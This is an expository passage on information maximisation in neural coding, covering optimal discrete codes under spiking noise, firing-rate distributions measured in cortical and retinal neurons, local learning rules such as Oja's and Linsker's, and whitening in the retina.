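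Let i(m) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of counts produced at a mean of m and the overall distribution of counts. The mutual information is the average of i(m). At the optimum, i(m) must be the same for every mean the neuron uses, because otherwise the neuron could gain information by using means with higher i(m) more often.

The best code uses a finite number of levels. If it used a continuous range of means, i(m) would be constant over that range and, because i(m) is analytic, all the way down to zero. But i(m) cannot be constant, because its slope contains the term ln m, which falls without limit as m approaches zero while the other terms remain finite.

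Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2022), in *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*, extend this argument to populations of neurons and to any spike-count noise that varies analytically with the mean. They assume that the neurons do not fire spontaneously and that the ranges over which different neurons' rates change do not overlap. As an intuitive explanation, they suggest that well-separated rates are easier to tell apart when spiking is noisy.

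When the maximum mean count is low enough, the best code has only two levels, silence and the maximum rate. Silence is noiseless, so any spike shows that the neuron is at its upper level. The only possible confusion arises when a neuron at its upper level happens not to fire, which has probability e^(−A). The upper level should occur with probability

w = 1/(1 − e^(−A) + e^(A/(e^A − 1))).

For a maximum mean of 2, w is about 0.45 and the neuron carries 0.71 bits.

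According to *Properties of the Support of the Capacity-Achieving Distribution* (Dytso, Barletta and Shamai, 2021), this two-level code is optimal if and only if the maximum mean spike count is below about 3.37. A third level appears at that point. A neuron that can fire 100 spikes per second reaches this count in a window of about 34 milliseconds. Shao and colleagues give windows of 10 to 50 milliseconds for cells in the mammalian retina, so the choice between two and three levels could matter for real neurons.

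Nikitin and colleagues found three levels at a maximum mean of 7 and four at 15. In *Improved Bounds on the Number of Support Points of the Capacity-Achieving Input*, Barletta, Dytso and Shamai (2024) proved that for large A the number of levels grows at least as fast as √A and at most in proportion to A. With more levels, the staircase approaches the smooth curve of the small-noise calculation.

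Binary tuning can also be optimal when the objective is reconstruction error rather than mutual information. In *Binary Tuning is Optimal for Neural Rate Coding with High Temporal Resolution*, Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik minimised the average squared error in reconstructing a uniformly distributed signal from the spike count. Two levels were best up to a maximum mean spike count of about 3. Above that, the best curve they found became continuous instead of gaining a third step. The two objectives therefore agree for short windows, but a staircase of more than two levels is specific to mutual information.

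Both groups acknowledge that measured response curves are usually smooth. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that the wrong stimulus or counting window could hide a step, or that neurons may not maximise information at all. Tsubo and colleagues use the discrete result to argue that cortical neurons do not maximise information.

A population of two-level neurons can produce a staircase if groups of neurons have different thresholds. Nikitin and colleagues point to the inner ear, where about 15 nerve fibres serve each receptor cell and seem to form two or three groups with different thresholds. Three groups would give four levels. At about 100 spikes per second per fibre, the fibres together fire 15 spikes in 10 milliseconds, which is enough for four levels to be best. Human hearing integrates sound over a similar time. This match is suggestive, but it relies on rounded figures and on treating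 the fibres as a single Poisson neuron.

Populations can also contain ON neurons, which fire for high values of the stimulus, OFF neurons, which fire for low ones, or both. Shao and colleagues show that the maximum information is the same for any mixture. By their formulas, ten two-level neurons with a maximum mean count of 2 together carry at most 2.9 bits. If all ten are ON neurons, each fires 0.98 spikes per window on average. With five of each kind, the average falls to 0.55, so the mixed population needs 44% fewer spikes.

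### Noise before and after the response curve

So far the noise has come from the output, but it can also enter with the stimulus. Suppose a response curve g(x) receives a stimulus with small noise of variance σ_in², and constant noise of variance σ_out² joins its output. Dividing the output noise by the slope of the curve expresses it in units of the stimulus:

total noise variance = σ_in² + σ_out²/g′(x)².

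A steeper response curve reduces the effect of output noise but not that of input noise. With only output noise, the best slope is proportional to the density of stimuli, p_X(x), as Laughlin predicted. If input noise dominates, maximising the information within the same output range makes the slope proportional to p_X(x)^(1/3). For Gaussian stimuli, this curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for output noise alone. The neuron gains little by amplifying common stimuli that are already noisy, so it should use more of its range for rare ones.

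With no output noise at all, the step would be reversible, so every strictly increasing curve would carry the same information.

Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, studied stronger noise in a model based on the retina. In the model, a Gaussian stimulus picks up noise, passes through a response curve with a limited range, generates Poisson-like noise, and then picks up further constant noise. They looked for the curve that minimised the squared error when a linear formula estimated the stimulus from the output. Simulations that maximised mutual information showed the same trends.

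Noise before the response curve made the best curve flatter, because it widened the range of inputs the curve had to cover. Constant noise after the curve made the best curve steeper, until the response was almost all-or-nothing and distinguished only above-average stimuli from below-average ones. Poisson-like noise also made the curve steeper, but shifted it so that many common stimuli produced little or no response.

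These differences remained even when Brinkman and colleagues matched the overall signal-to-noise ratio. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of a response curve whether a neuron is efficient unless we know where its noise arises. Brinkman and colleagues note that Laughlin's prediction assumes equal downstream noise at every response level. A neuron with different noise could depart from that prediction and still be efficient.

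The source of noise also affects how two neurons should share a stimulus. Brinkman and colleagues found that the neurons' response ranges should overlap if each receives a lot of independent input noise, because averaging their outputs reduces the noise. If both receive the same noise, averaging does not help, so they should cover different ranges. Noise also affects how much redundancy is useful in linear networks.

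### What goes wrong when a rule maximises output entropy alone

If the noise is small and its size at each output is known, the rule can account for it by rescaling the output before maximising entropy. For Poisson noise, it should maximise the entropy of √m instead of m, because the noise is roughly constant on the square-root scale. The best distribution of √m is then uniform, which gives m the 1/√m density derived above.

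With strong noise, maximising output entropy can lead to very poor codes. The table compares four codes for a Poisson neuron with a maximum mean count of 2:

| How the neuron responds | Entropy of the spike count (bits) | Noise entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate for every stimulus | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Maximum rate for 95% of stimuli, silence for the rest | 2.47 | 2.33 | 0.14 |
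| Mean counts spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 1.96 | 1.72 | 0.24 |
| Maximum rate for 45% of stimuli, silence for the rest | 1.81 | 1.10 | 0.71 |

A rule that used only silence and the maximum rate, and maximised the entropy of the spike count, would produce the second code, which carries a fifth as much information as the best one. Maximising the entropy of the mean count would produce the third code, which carries about a third as much as the best. The best code has the lowest output entropy of the four.

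To find the best code, a learning rule needs to account for the noise entropy as well. A neuron's outputs alone do not reveal it, because varied spike counts could come from varied stimuli or from noise. The rule must either compare responses to repeated presentations of the same stimulus or rely on an assumption about how the noise depends on the output.

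## Do recorded neurons show the predicted distributions?

When noise is small and a neuron has an energy budget, Infomax predicts that its firing rate will follow an exponential distribution over time as the animal meets its usual range of stimuli. Testing this requires recording one neuron long enough to measure how often it fires at each rate. Many published histograms instead show the average rates of many neurons, with one value for each neuron.

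A histogram of many neurons' average rates can have a completely different shape from a histogram of one neuron's rate over time. If 100 neurons each fire at a constant rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across the neurons, the histogram of averages has the predicted shape. But no neuron ever changes its rate, so the rates carry no information about the stimulus. If instead each neuron's rate follows an exponential distribution over time, with a mean of 5 spikes per second, every neuron matches the prediction, but the histogram of averages is a single bar at 5.

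### Average rates across neurons

Average firing rates across neurons are often close to log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a Gaussian. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 145 neurons in awake rats. They attached a glass electrode to each cell, which let them include rarely firing neurons that standard electrodes tend to miss. Before each sound, the median rate was 2.8 spikes per second and the mean was 4.9. About 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes.

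An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 3.4, and 19% of the neurons would produce half the spikes, so the busiest neurons hardly distinguish the two shapes. The shapes differ at low rates, where an exponential distribution peaks and a log-normal one falls towards zero, and Hromádka and colleagues found that the log-normal fitted better there. But their histogram covered only non-zero rates, because zero has no logarithm, so completely silent neurons could not be evidence against the log-normal.

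Other recordings suggest that the log-normal is only an approximation. In *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate*, taking logarithms brought firing rates in the primary visual cortex closer to a Gaussian, but the log rates still failed a normality test in three of the four groups of animals. Recordings from several forebrain areas, in *brain state transitions primarily impact spontaneous rate slow firing neurons*, included more very slow-firing neurons than a log-normal distribution predicts.

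A simple mechanism produces the skew. Each neuron adds up many inputs, so total input should follow a roughly Gaussian distribution across neurons. Roxin, Brunel and colleagues (2011) argue that the neurons' response curve stretches the upper part of this distribution. In a living brain, random fluctuations trigger many of the spikes while the average input is still below the firing threshold, and the firing rate climbs more and more steeply as the input rises. If each extra unit of input multiplied the rate by the same factor, the rates would be exactly log-normal.

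Petersen and Berg (2016), in *Lognormal firing rate distribution reveals prominent fluctuation–driven regime in spinal motor networks*, checked parts of this account in turtles making scratching movements. They measured the voltage inside 68 spinal neurons and judged that fluctuations were driving the spikes in 50 of them. In those 50, the voltage below threshold varied almost symmetrically, as expected with Gaussian input. Firing rates across the 200 to 300 neurons they recorded alongside were close to log-normal. Neurons also differ in the number and strength of the connections they receive. Vegué, Allard and Desrosiers (2023), in *Firing rate distributions in plastic networks of spiking neurons*, show mathematically how both differences spread out the average rates.

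These explanations don't require neurons to optimise anything, but models that do optimise can produce the same shape. The simulated neurons in *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses* had log-normal rates. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, the learning rules push all 1,536 units towards the same average rate, but the distribution of their measured average rates on natural images was still broad and nearly log-normal.

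If identical neurons share one energy budget, infomax predicts that they should have the same average firing rate. For example, two noiseless neurons that each average one spike per interval have a total entropy of 4 bits. If one fires five times as often as the other and the total number of spikes stays the same, the entropy falls to about 3.6 bits. This loss is less than a tenth of the entropy, so even a small advantage elsewhere could make the imbalance worthwhile.

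Scheler (2017), in *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian*, reports that across several brain areas, average firing rates differed five- to sevenfold between neurons, while each neuron's own standard deviation was only 0.3 to 1 times its mean. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the geometric distribution of spike counts has one larger than its mean.

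In Scheler's data from 100 neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the variance was about twice the mean in nearly every neuron. A geometric distribution with mean μ has a variance 1 + μ times its mean, so if the neurons followed this distribution, the ratio would have been higher in neurons that fired more. However, these neurons were responding to 77 chosen images rather than the mixture of scenes a monkey normally sees.

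### Spike counts during natural scenes

Baddeley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of Neurons in Primary and Inferior Temporal Visual Cortices to Natural Scenes*, came closer to the conditions the prediction assumes. They showed videos of natural scenes to anaesthetised cats and awake macaques, and recorded from the cats' primary visual cortex and the macaques' inferior temporal cortex. Spike counts were approximately exponentially distributed in both areas, whether counted over 50 milliseconds or 5 seconds. They concluded that the neurons maximise the information they can carry at a fixed average firing rate.

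In *Firing Rate Distributions and Efficiency of Information Transmission* (1999), Treves, Panzeri and colleagues tested the exponential distribution more strictly, on largely the same monkey recordings. They used 15 neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. Two macaques watched a five-minute video of familiar laboratory scenes while moving their eyes freely. Some neurons were recorded during more than one showing, which gave 22 data sets. For each set, they counted spikes in windows of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, making 110 histograms in total.

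They compared each histogram with four models and rejected a model if a mismatch that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They then repeated the comparison with 14 neurons from another monkey, which looked at 65 still images.

| Model of the spike counts | Parameters per video data set | Rejected for video (of 110) | Rejected for still images (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 110 | 56 |
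| Exponential | 1 | 92 | 42 |
| Gaussian input, slow fluctuations only | 6 | 106 | 50 |
| Gaussian input, slow and fast fluctuations | 11 | 17 | 1 |

The exponential distribution failed mostly at low spike counts. Many neurons were silent less often, and fired just a few spikes more often, than it predicts, so their histograms peaked above zero. The upper tails looked roughly exponential.

The model that fitted best contains no optimisation. It assumes that the current h into the neuron has slow fluctuations, which change its average from one window to the next, and fast ones within each window. Both are Gaussian. The neuron is silent when h is below a threshold T and fires in proportion to h − T above it. Averaging over fast fluctuations of standard deviation σ_F gives a rate of

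r = σ_F [φ(z) + zΦ(z)], with z = (h − T)/σ_F,

where h is now the average current in the window, φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

The fast fluctuations round off the sharp corner at the threshold. Treves and colleagues measure current by the firing rate it would add above threshold. If σ_F is 50 spikes per second, raising the average input from 50 below threshold to threshold increases the rate from about 4 to 20 spikes per second. Raising the input by another 50 increases the rate to about 54. This upward curve stretches the upper part of the Gaussian into a nearly exponential tail, but the distribution need not peak at zero.

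The comparison is uneven because the exponential has one parameter, the mean rate, taken directly from the data, while the rival model has eleven, which Treves and colleagues adjusted to improve the fit. Their statistical test allowed for this, and the number of parameters does not fully explain the results, since the model with slow fluctuations alone has six and did worse than the exponential. If the eleven-parameter model is right, the combined variance of the slow and fast fluctuations should not depend on the window, even though Treves and colleagues fitted the size of each separately for every window. In most data sets the combined variance stayed roughly constant. The share from fast fluctuations grew from about 0.2 in the shortest windows to between 0.6 and 0.7 in the longest.

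The rival model is not exactly right either. It failed 17 of the 110 tests, whereas a true model would have failed about one. The tests also overlap, because the five windows contain the same spikes, so 92 rejections are much weaker evidence than they would be from 92 separate experiments. The number of rejections also does not measure how badly a model fits, because five minutes of video contains 6,000 windows of 50 milliseconds, enough to detect small departures from any simple formula. Baddeley and colleagues could therefore call the counts approximately exponential, and Treves and colleagues could reject the exponential, without either being wrong.

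Treves and colleagues also asked how efficiently the responses carried information. If a neuron's average response to image i is r_i, and r̄ is its mean over all images, then over a very short time it carries

χ = average of (r_i/r̄) log₂(r_i/r̄)

bits per spike. They divided χ by its highest possible value for a neuron with the same sparseness, a = r̄²/(average of r_i²). This maximum is log₂(1/a), and a neuron reaches it by staying silent for some images and firing at one fixed rate for all the others. The average score for still images was 0.55 to 0.65, depending on the window. For the video it was 0.64 at 400 milliseconds and 0.59 at 800.

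These scores do not add to the evidence against the exponential distribution, because a neuron whose average responses followed it exactly would score about the same. For that neuron, a would be ½, the maximum would be one bit per spike, and χ would be (1 − 0.577)/ln 2, or 0.61. Like the recorded neurons, it would fall short of the two-level code that is best for short windows.

Comparing the spikes' information with their entropy gives stronger evidence against the original argument. In windows of 6 to 12 milliseconds, the information about which image the monkey was viewing was only about a ninth of the entropy of the spikes. Most of the variation in firing was therefore noise, so the entropy of the spike count, which the exponential distribution maximises, indicates little about how much information a neuron conveys.

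### Intervals between spikes in rat cortex

A neuron's rate at any moment is hard to measure because many different rates could produce the same few spikes, so Tsubo and colleagues inferred it from the intervals between spikes. They analysed 64 neurons from the sensorimotor cortex of rats that pushed, held and pulled a lever for a reward. Each recording contained more than 2,000 spikes.

An exponential distribution of rates should leave a recognisable mark on the intervals. If a neuron fires randomly at rate r, its intervals T have the density re^(−rT). Averaging this over an exponential distribution of rates with mean μ gives

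P(T) = ∫ re^(−rT) (1/μ)e^(−r/μ) dr = μ/(1 + μT)².

For long intervals, P(T) follows a power law with an exponent of 2. It is proportional to T⁻², so an interval twice as long is a quarter as likely. If firing is more regular than random, the distribution of short intervals changes but the exponent stays the same.

Tsubo and colleagues found power-law tails in 46 of the 64 neurons, with exponents from 1.37 to 4.08. They judged this by fitting a straight line to a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a fairly lenient test. Only three neurons had tails well described by an exponential, which is what a few fixed firing rates would produce. The discrete codes that are optimal under strong noise therefore did not fit these neurons either.

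The predicted exponent of 2 assumes that the exponential describes the share of intervals produced at each rate. If it instead describes the share of time that a neuron spends at each rate, which is closer to what an energy budget limits, high rates contribute more intervals and the exponent becomes 3. But no single value could match such a wide range.

To account for the range, Tsubo and colleagues added a second constraint. As well as limiting the mean rate, they limited the average uncertainty about the length of an interval when the rate is known. Slow firing makes this uncertainty larger, and halving the rate adds one bit. The constraint therefore acts as a cost of −ln r, and the general solution for a maximum-entropy distribution becomes

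p(r) ∝ r^(α−1) e^(−βr).

This is a gamma distribution, and it predicts intervals with a power-law exponent of α + 1. When α is 1, the new constraint has no effect and the rates are exponential. A tighter limit on uncertainty raises α and makes very low rates less common. If α is 3, the most common rate is two-thirds of the mean instead of zero.

The theory now covers most of the recorded neurons, but it allows each neuron to have its own limit on uncertainty. Nobody measured these limits independently, so any exponent of 2 or more fits some choice of limit. Exponents below 2 do not fit, because they would require α below 1, which an upper limit on uncertainty cannot produce. Six neurons had a fitted α below 1, three of them significantly so. Tsubo and colleagues leave open whether something else causes the power laws, such as synchronised inputs or network structure.

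### Transmitter release at a fly's muscle

The mismatch that Goldfein and Marzen found at the neuromuscular junction of fruit fly larvae also depends on an indirect measurement. Infomax predicts how often each transmitter concentration should occur, but the available data were release probabilities. They read these off a published histogram and converted them into concentrations by multiplying each probability by 50 release sites and by 10,000 molecules per packet of transmitter, then dividing by the volume of the gap between nerve and muscle. They estimated that volume from an area of 139 square micrometres and a width of 20 nanometres.

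The figure of 10,000 is a standard estimate for acetylcholine, but the fly's junction uses glutamate. Goldfein and Marzen note that the true number could be as low as 5,000, which would lower the estimated concentrations and make the mismatch worse. They think the gap is too large for such adjustments to close, because the observed concentrations would suit receptors about a thousand times more sensitive than the real ones. Oddly, the prediction for acetylcholine junctions, whose receptors are much more sensitive, came closer to the fly data.

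The assumed volume matters far more than the number of molecules. If the 10,000 molecules from one packet were still within 300 nanometres of their release site, their concentration would be about 2.9 millimolar, almost enough to open half of the more sensitive receptors.

The histogram also raises the problem described at the start of this section. It shows how the probability of release varies between sites, and the conversion treats each site's probability as if all 50 sites shared it. The Infomax prediction, however, is about how the concentration at a receptor varies over time. A junction with many unreliable sites could still vary its total output optimally by changing how often the nerve fires.

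### What a good fit can show

Every distribution is a maximum-entropy distribution under some constraint. For any density p(y) that is never zero, define c(y) = −ln p(y) and fix the average of c(y) at its value under p. Maximising entropy with Lagrange multipliers then gives p itself. A constraint that reproduces a neuron's firing rates is therefore evidence of optimisation only if there is an independent reason to think that the neuron is under that constraint. The exponential prediction was a fair test in this respect, because the mean rate is easy to measure and leaves nothing to adjust. The prediction fitted the tails of the histograms well but the low counts badly.

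Even a good exponential fit would not have settled whether an optimisation principle shapes the distributions, because Gaussian inputs and a threshold also produce nearly exponential tails. Treves and colleagues concluded that their data were consistent with there being no such principle. The success of their model does not rule one out, because the model describes how a distribution arises from a neuron's input and threshold, and learning could have set both. In the video recordings, the average input ranged from about 60 spikes per second below threshold to 30 above. The model takes these values from the data, whereas a theory of optimisation should predict them.

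Laughlin's test on the fly's eye was stronger in this way because it derived the predicted response curve from measurements of scenery. A comparable test in cortex would change the inputs. The model of slow and fast fluctuations predicts that a neuron's distribution of rates would change if its input became stronger or more variable while its threshold and gain stayed the same. A neuron with an exponential target would instead adjust its threshold and gain until the old distribution returned.

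## Learning rules for linear networks

In a linear network with Gaussian inputs, learning can change only how strongly each unit responds to each input pattern and how much it duplicates its neighbours, not the shape of its output distribution. Mutual information has a simple formula here, and a local learning rule can maximise it.

### The information in Gaussian signals

Suppose a layer receives a signal s with noise n added to it, and further noise ν joins the outputs:

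y = W(s + n) + ν.

W is the matrix of weights. The signal and the noise are Gaussian, and the noise is independent, with variance A on every input and B on every output. A covariance matrix K lists the variance of each output and the covariance of each pair. If there are M outputs, their joint entropy is ½ log₂[(2πe)^M det K] bits. Here the covariance of the outputs is

K_total = WSWᵀ + K_noise, with K_noise = A WWᵀ + B Id,

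where S is the covariance of the signal and Id is the identity matrix. Once the signal is known, only the noise remains. Subtracting its entropy from the total gives

I = ½ log₂(det K_total / det K_noise).

The square root of a determinant is proportional to the volume that a cloud of outputs fills. The information is therefore the logarithm of the number of noise clouds that would fit inside the cloud of all outputs, and doubling that number adds one bit.

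Real signals are rarely Gaussian. Linsker applies the same formula to them as an "as-if-Gaussian" measure, arguing that a network may store only the means and covariances of its outputs. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so if the noise is Gaussian, the formula gives an upper limit on the true information.

### Redundancy against diversity

Take two units with noise only on their outputs. Let V₁ and V₂ be their output variances before the noise joins, and ρ the correlation between them. Working out the determinants gives

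I = ½ log₂[1 + (V₁ + V₂)/B + V₁V₂(1 − ρ²)/B²].

When B is large, the last term has little effect, and the two units should maximise their total variance. Both should carry the strongest signal available, even though this makes them redundant. When B is small, the last term dominates, and for given variances it is largest when the outputs are uncorrelated.

For example, suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and each unit's squared weights sum to 1. A unit that adds the inputs has an output variance of 1.8, and one that subtracts them has a variance of 0.2.

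| Noise variance B | Both units carry the sum (bits) | One carries the sum, the other the difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 4.25 | 5.95 |

The best weights change gradually between these extremes. Linsker's equations imply that both units should carry the sum when B is at least 0.45. Below 0.45, their weights move apart, and the two weight vectors approach a right angle as the noise vanishes.

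Two units that copy the two inputs have perpendicular weights but correlated outputs, and they also carry 5.95 bits at the lower noise level. Their combined variance is the same, 2, but they split it evenly, which makes up for their correlation. Decorrelation is strictly better when the limit applies to each unit's output variance, as it might for a neuron with a limited range of firing rates. Copying the inputs then loses about 0.74 bits when noise is low.

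Linsker shows that noise in the connections has the same effect as the limit on squared weights. If every connection adds independent noise of variance B, the variance of the noise in a unit's output is B times the sum of its squared weights. Scaling up all the weights then adds no information, so only their relative sizes matter.

Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, argues that noise determines where a network should add redundancy and where it should remove it. This could explain why neighbouring cells in an efficient sensory system respond to similar things.

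### Oja's rule and principal components

With noise only on the output, a single unit carries more information the larger its output variance, V = wᵀSw. The gradient of V with respect to the weights is 2Sw. A Hebbian step changes the weights by ηxy, which averages to ηSw, so Hebbian learning on average moves the weights in the direction that increases V fastest.

Linsker compares the unit to a committee that decides by weighted vote. Members who usually agree with the committee's decisions gain votes, and those who usually disagree lose them. Over time the influential members agree more often, and the committee's recommendations become stronger in one direction or the other.

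If the squared weights must add up to 1, a Lagrange multiplier λ gives the condition for the largest variance:

Sw = λw.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of S, and each gives an output variance equal to its eigenvalue λ. The best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, known as the first principal component. In the two-input example, this is the sum of the inputs.

To keep the weights at length 1, we could divide them by their new length after each Hebbian step. For a small learning rate that length is about 1 + ηy², so the combined step is approximately

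Δw_j = ηy(x_j − yw_j).

Oja's rule combines a Hebbian term with a decay term that grows with the unit's own activity. Each weight update depends only on the synapse's input, its current weight and the unit's output. Linsker credits Oja with showing that a Hebb-type rule could find the principal component exactly.

To see why the rule works, we can split the weights into parts a_k along the eigenvectors. On average, each part changes in proportion to a_k(λ_k − V). A unit that starts by copying one input has V = 1. Its response to the sum of the inputs grows because the sum's eigenvalue, 1.8, is greater than V, while its response to the difference shrinks. V then rises until it reaches 1.8, when only the response to the sum remains.

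Several units that follow Oja's rule separately all learn the same component. To make them differ, Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, put the units in order and subtracted from each one's input whatever it and the earlier units already represent:

Δw_ij = ηy_i(x_j − Σ_{k≤i} w_kj y_k).

Sanger proved that the units converge to the principal components in order of variance, provided the learning rate falls slowly enough towards zero. The rule also avoids calculating the full covariance matrix. With 4,000 inputs, that matrix has 16 million entries, while a network with 16 outputs needs 64,000 products of inputs and outputs at each step.

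Sanger wanted a linear formula to reconstruct the inputs with the least squared error, which Sanger notes is generally not the same as maximising information. In the two-input example, Sanger's rule finds the sum and the difference of the inputs whatever the noise, but with a noise variance of 1 the layer carries more information if both units represent the sum.

### Linsker's two-phase algorithm

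To maximise information for a whole layer, a rule must follow the slope of the determinant formula. If x = s + n is the noisy input, this slope, in nats, is

dI/dW = ⟨K_total⁻¹ y xᵀ⟩ (signal plus noise) − ⟨K_noise⁻¹ y xᵀ⟩ (noise alone),

where the angle brackets are averages over the inputs named beside them. Each term resembles a Hebbian product of output and input, except that an inverse matrix multiplies the outputs. A synapse can't compute that inverse, because it depends on how all the outputs vary together.

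Linsker (1992), in *Local Synaptic Learning Rules Suffice to Maximize Mutual Information*, uses connections between the output units to supply it. Suppose the units start with outputs y and repeatedly update a second set of activities v:

v ← v + α(y − Kv).

The activities stop changing when Kv = y, which means v = K⁻¹y. For a small enough α, the process always settles. The lateral connection between units i and k needs a strength of −αK_ik, and it can estimate K_ik by averaging the product y_i y_k. The learning then goes as follows:

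1. Present signal plus noise, and compute the outputs y.
2. Adjust each lateral connection towards −αy_i y_k. This is an anti-Hebbian step. (A unit's connection to itself moves towards 1 − αy_i².)
3. Let the lateral connections act until the activities settle at v.
4. Change each feedforward weight by +ηv_i x_j, a Hebbian step.
5. Present noise alone and repeat the process with a separate set of lateral strengths, but change each feedforward weight by −ηv_i x_j, an anti-Hebbian step.

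The lateral connections must learn faster than the feedforward ones, or they will hold out-of-date estimates of the covariances.

The case of one input and one unit shows what the noise phase contributes. With a signal variance of σ², the average changes in the two phases are proportional to

w(σ² + A)/[w²(σ² + A) + B] and −wA/(w²A + B).

If noise enters only before the weight, B is zero and the two changes, 1/w and −1/w, cancel. This is correct because a larger weight adds no information in this case. Without the noise phase, the weight would keep growing. If B is above zero, the total change still increases the weight, so the network also needs a limit such as a fixed output variance.

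Each feedforward synapse needs its input x_j, the settled activity v_i of the unit it feeds, and a signal indicating the current phase. Each lateral synapse needs the phase signal and the activities y_i and y_k from before the units settled. The rule is therefore local in the sense used earlier, with the phase as a broadcast signal. *A Local Learning Rule That Enables Information Maximization for Arbitrary Input Distributions* (Linsker, 1997) extends a local rule to nonlinear units.

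It is less clear whether neurons could follow this schedule. The units must hold their inputs steady while v settles, and each lateral connection must store two strengths and switch between them. Two sets of synapses, each active in a different phase, could replace the switching connections.

The noise phase is harder to arrange because the network needs periods when its inputs contain noise but no signal, and this noise must have the same statistics as the noise during perception. Activity in darkness would not reproduce the noise of daytime vision, because random variation in the number of photons increases with light. The noise phase is unnecessary if all the noise is added after the weights are applied, because K_noise is then constant.

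By 1990, Linsker had found an earlier local algorithm for certain networks. He wrote that such algorithms made it more plausible that biological networks could maximise information, but did not show that they do.

### Centre-surround filters

To find out which filters Infomax favours, Linsker solved the problem for a ring of input cells with the same correlations everywhere and one output cell at each position. If every output cell applies the same pattern of weights around its own position, the information separates into spatial frequencies, the rates at which a pattern alternates across space:

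I = ½ Σ_k log₂(1 + λ_k z_k/B).

Here λ_k is the signal power at frequency k, and z_k is the square of the filter's gain. With squared weights adding up to 1, the best solution is

z_k = max(L − B/λ_k, 0),

where L is set so that the gains use up the allowance. Engineers call this water-filling. If B/λ_k is the height of the ground at each frequency, z_k is the depth of water poured over it. Frequencies with strong signals get the most gain, and those where B/λ_k is above the water level get none. In one example with 64 cells and smoothly varying inputs, only the 13 lowest frequencies had any gain.

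The solution sets the gain at each frequency but not the phase, which determines how the waves line up. Depending on the phases chosen, the filter can be compact or spread across the whole ring while carrying the same information.

Linsker removed this ambiguity by making longer connections noisier. With 32 cells, numerical optimisation then produced a filter with an excitatory centre and a shallow inhibitory surround, like the receptive fields of many cells in the retina. Reversing all the signs gave an equally good filter, with an inhibitory centre. As the noise increased, the centre widened, the surround weakened, and neighbouring cells' filters overlapped more, which is the same trade-off between redundancy and diversity as in the two-unit network.

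The surround deepened when Linsker fixed the variance of each cell's output and then added moderate noise to that output. Nearby inputs tend to rise and fall together, so a filter without a surround would use much of its limited range to signal overall brightness. Subtracting the surroundings frees that range for local differences. When the added noise was over a hundred times greater, the surround became shallower again.

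The same method also applies to inputs that vary over time. A single cell that receives delayed copies of its input learns positive weights for recent inputs and negative weights for earlier ones, so it responds to a mixture of the input and its rate of change.

These filters came from numerical optimisation, not from the two-phase learning rule. The penalty on long connections built in their compactness. The surround is more informative because it appeared without any built-in requirement to subtract one region from another.

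### Whitening and how the retina adapts to light

The power of natural scenes falls with spatial frequency f, roughly as 1/f². If noise is low and the total output variance is fixed, the information increases with the product of the output powers at all frequencies. Because these powers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal, which requires a gain proportional to f. Equalising the powers in this way is called whitening, and it removes the correlations between cells at different positions.

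Photon noise has about the same power at every frequency, so a filter that whitened everything would greatly amplify noise at high frequencies, where the signal is weak. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, therefore reduced redundancy while preserving a set amount of information. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) split the problem into two steps, first filtering out the noise and then whitening what remains. Doi, in *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons*, notes that this sequence is only an approximate solution.

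The balance between the steps depends on the light level. Signal power rises with the square of the light level, whereas photon noise power rises only in proportion to it. If signal power falls with frequency as 1/f², the frequency at which signal and noise power are equal is proportional to the square root of the light level, so a hundredfold drop in light makes that frequency ten times lower.

In bright light, the best filter should therefore suppress the lowest frequencies and respond most strongly to intermediate ones. In dim light, it should pass low frequencies and remove the rest. So as the light dims, a cell's inhibitory surround should fade and the cell should average over a wider area.

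The theory also predicts how contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the smallest contrast that produces a given response, changes with light level. At low spatial frequencies, sensitivity should stay about the same, which is Weber's law. At high spatial frequencies, it should increase in proportion to the square root of the light level, which is the De Vries–Rose law, so a hundredfold increase in light should raise sensitivity tenfold.

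Atick compared these predictions with several sets of older measurements. To test the whitening prediction, Atick took contrast sensitivity curves that De Valois and colleagues and Kelly had measured in bright light, and multiplied them by the 1/f amplitude of natural scenes. The results were flat at low frequencies, up to about the peak of each sensitivity curve, as whitening requires. The test is fairly specific because scene statistics alone determine the predicted slope at these frequencies.

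Atick compared the predicted effect of light level with Van Nes and Bouman's measurements of human contrast sensitivity at light levels ten times apart. The predicted curves matched the measurements reasonably well, including the change from suppressing low frequencies to passing them. Atick calls this a parameter-free prediction, but the model has constants for the eye's optics, the noise and the overall gain. Because these constants stay the same at every light level, the comparison is a better test of how the curves change with light than of the shape of any one curve. Most theories in which the eye averages out photon noise would also predict some blurring in dim light.

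Recordings from single retinal cells match the theory less closely than results from human observers do. Both cats and macaques show the change in filtering as the light dims, but the best spatial frequency shifts less in single cells than in human observers. Atick suggests that this is because the theory treats all cells as identical, whereas a person's sensitivity depends on many cells with different filters. That may be right, but human performance also depends on processing after the retina, so it tests retinal coding only indirectly. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025) found in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* that shifts of gaze can make retinal cells fire together, contrary to the prediction of decorrelation.

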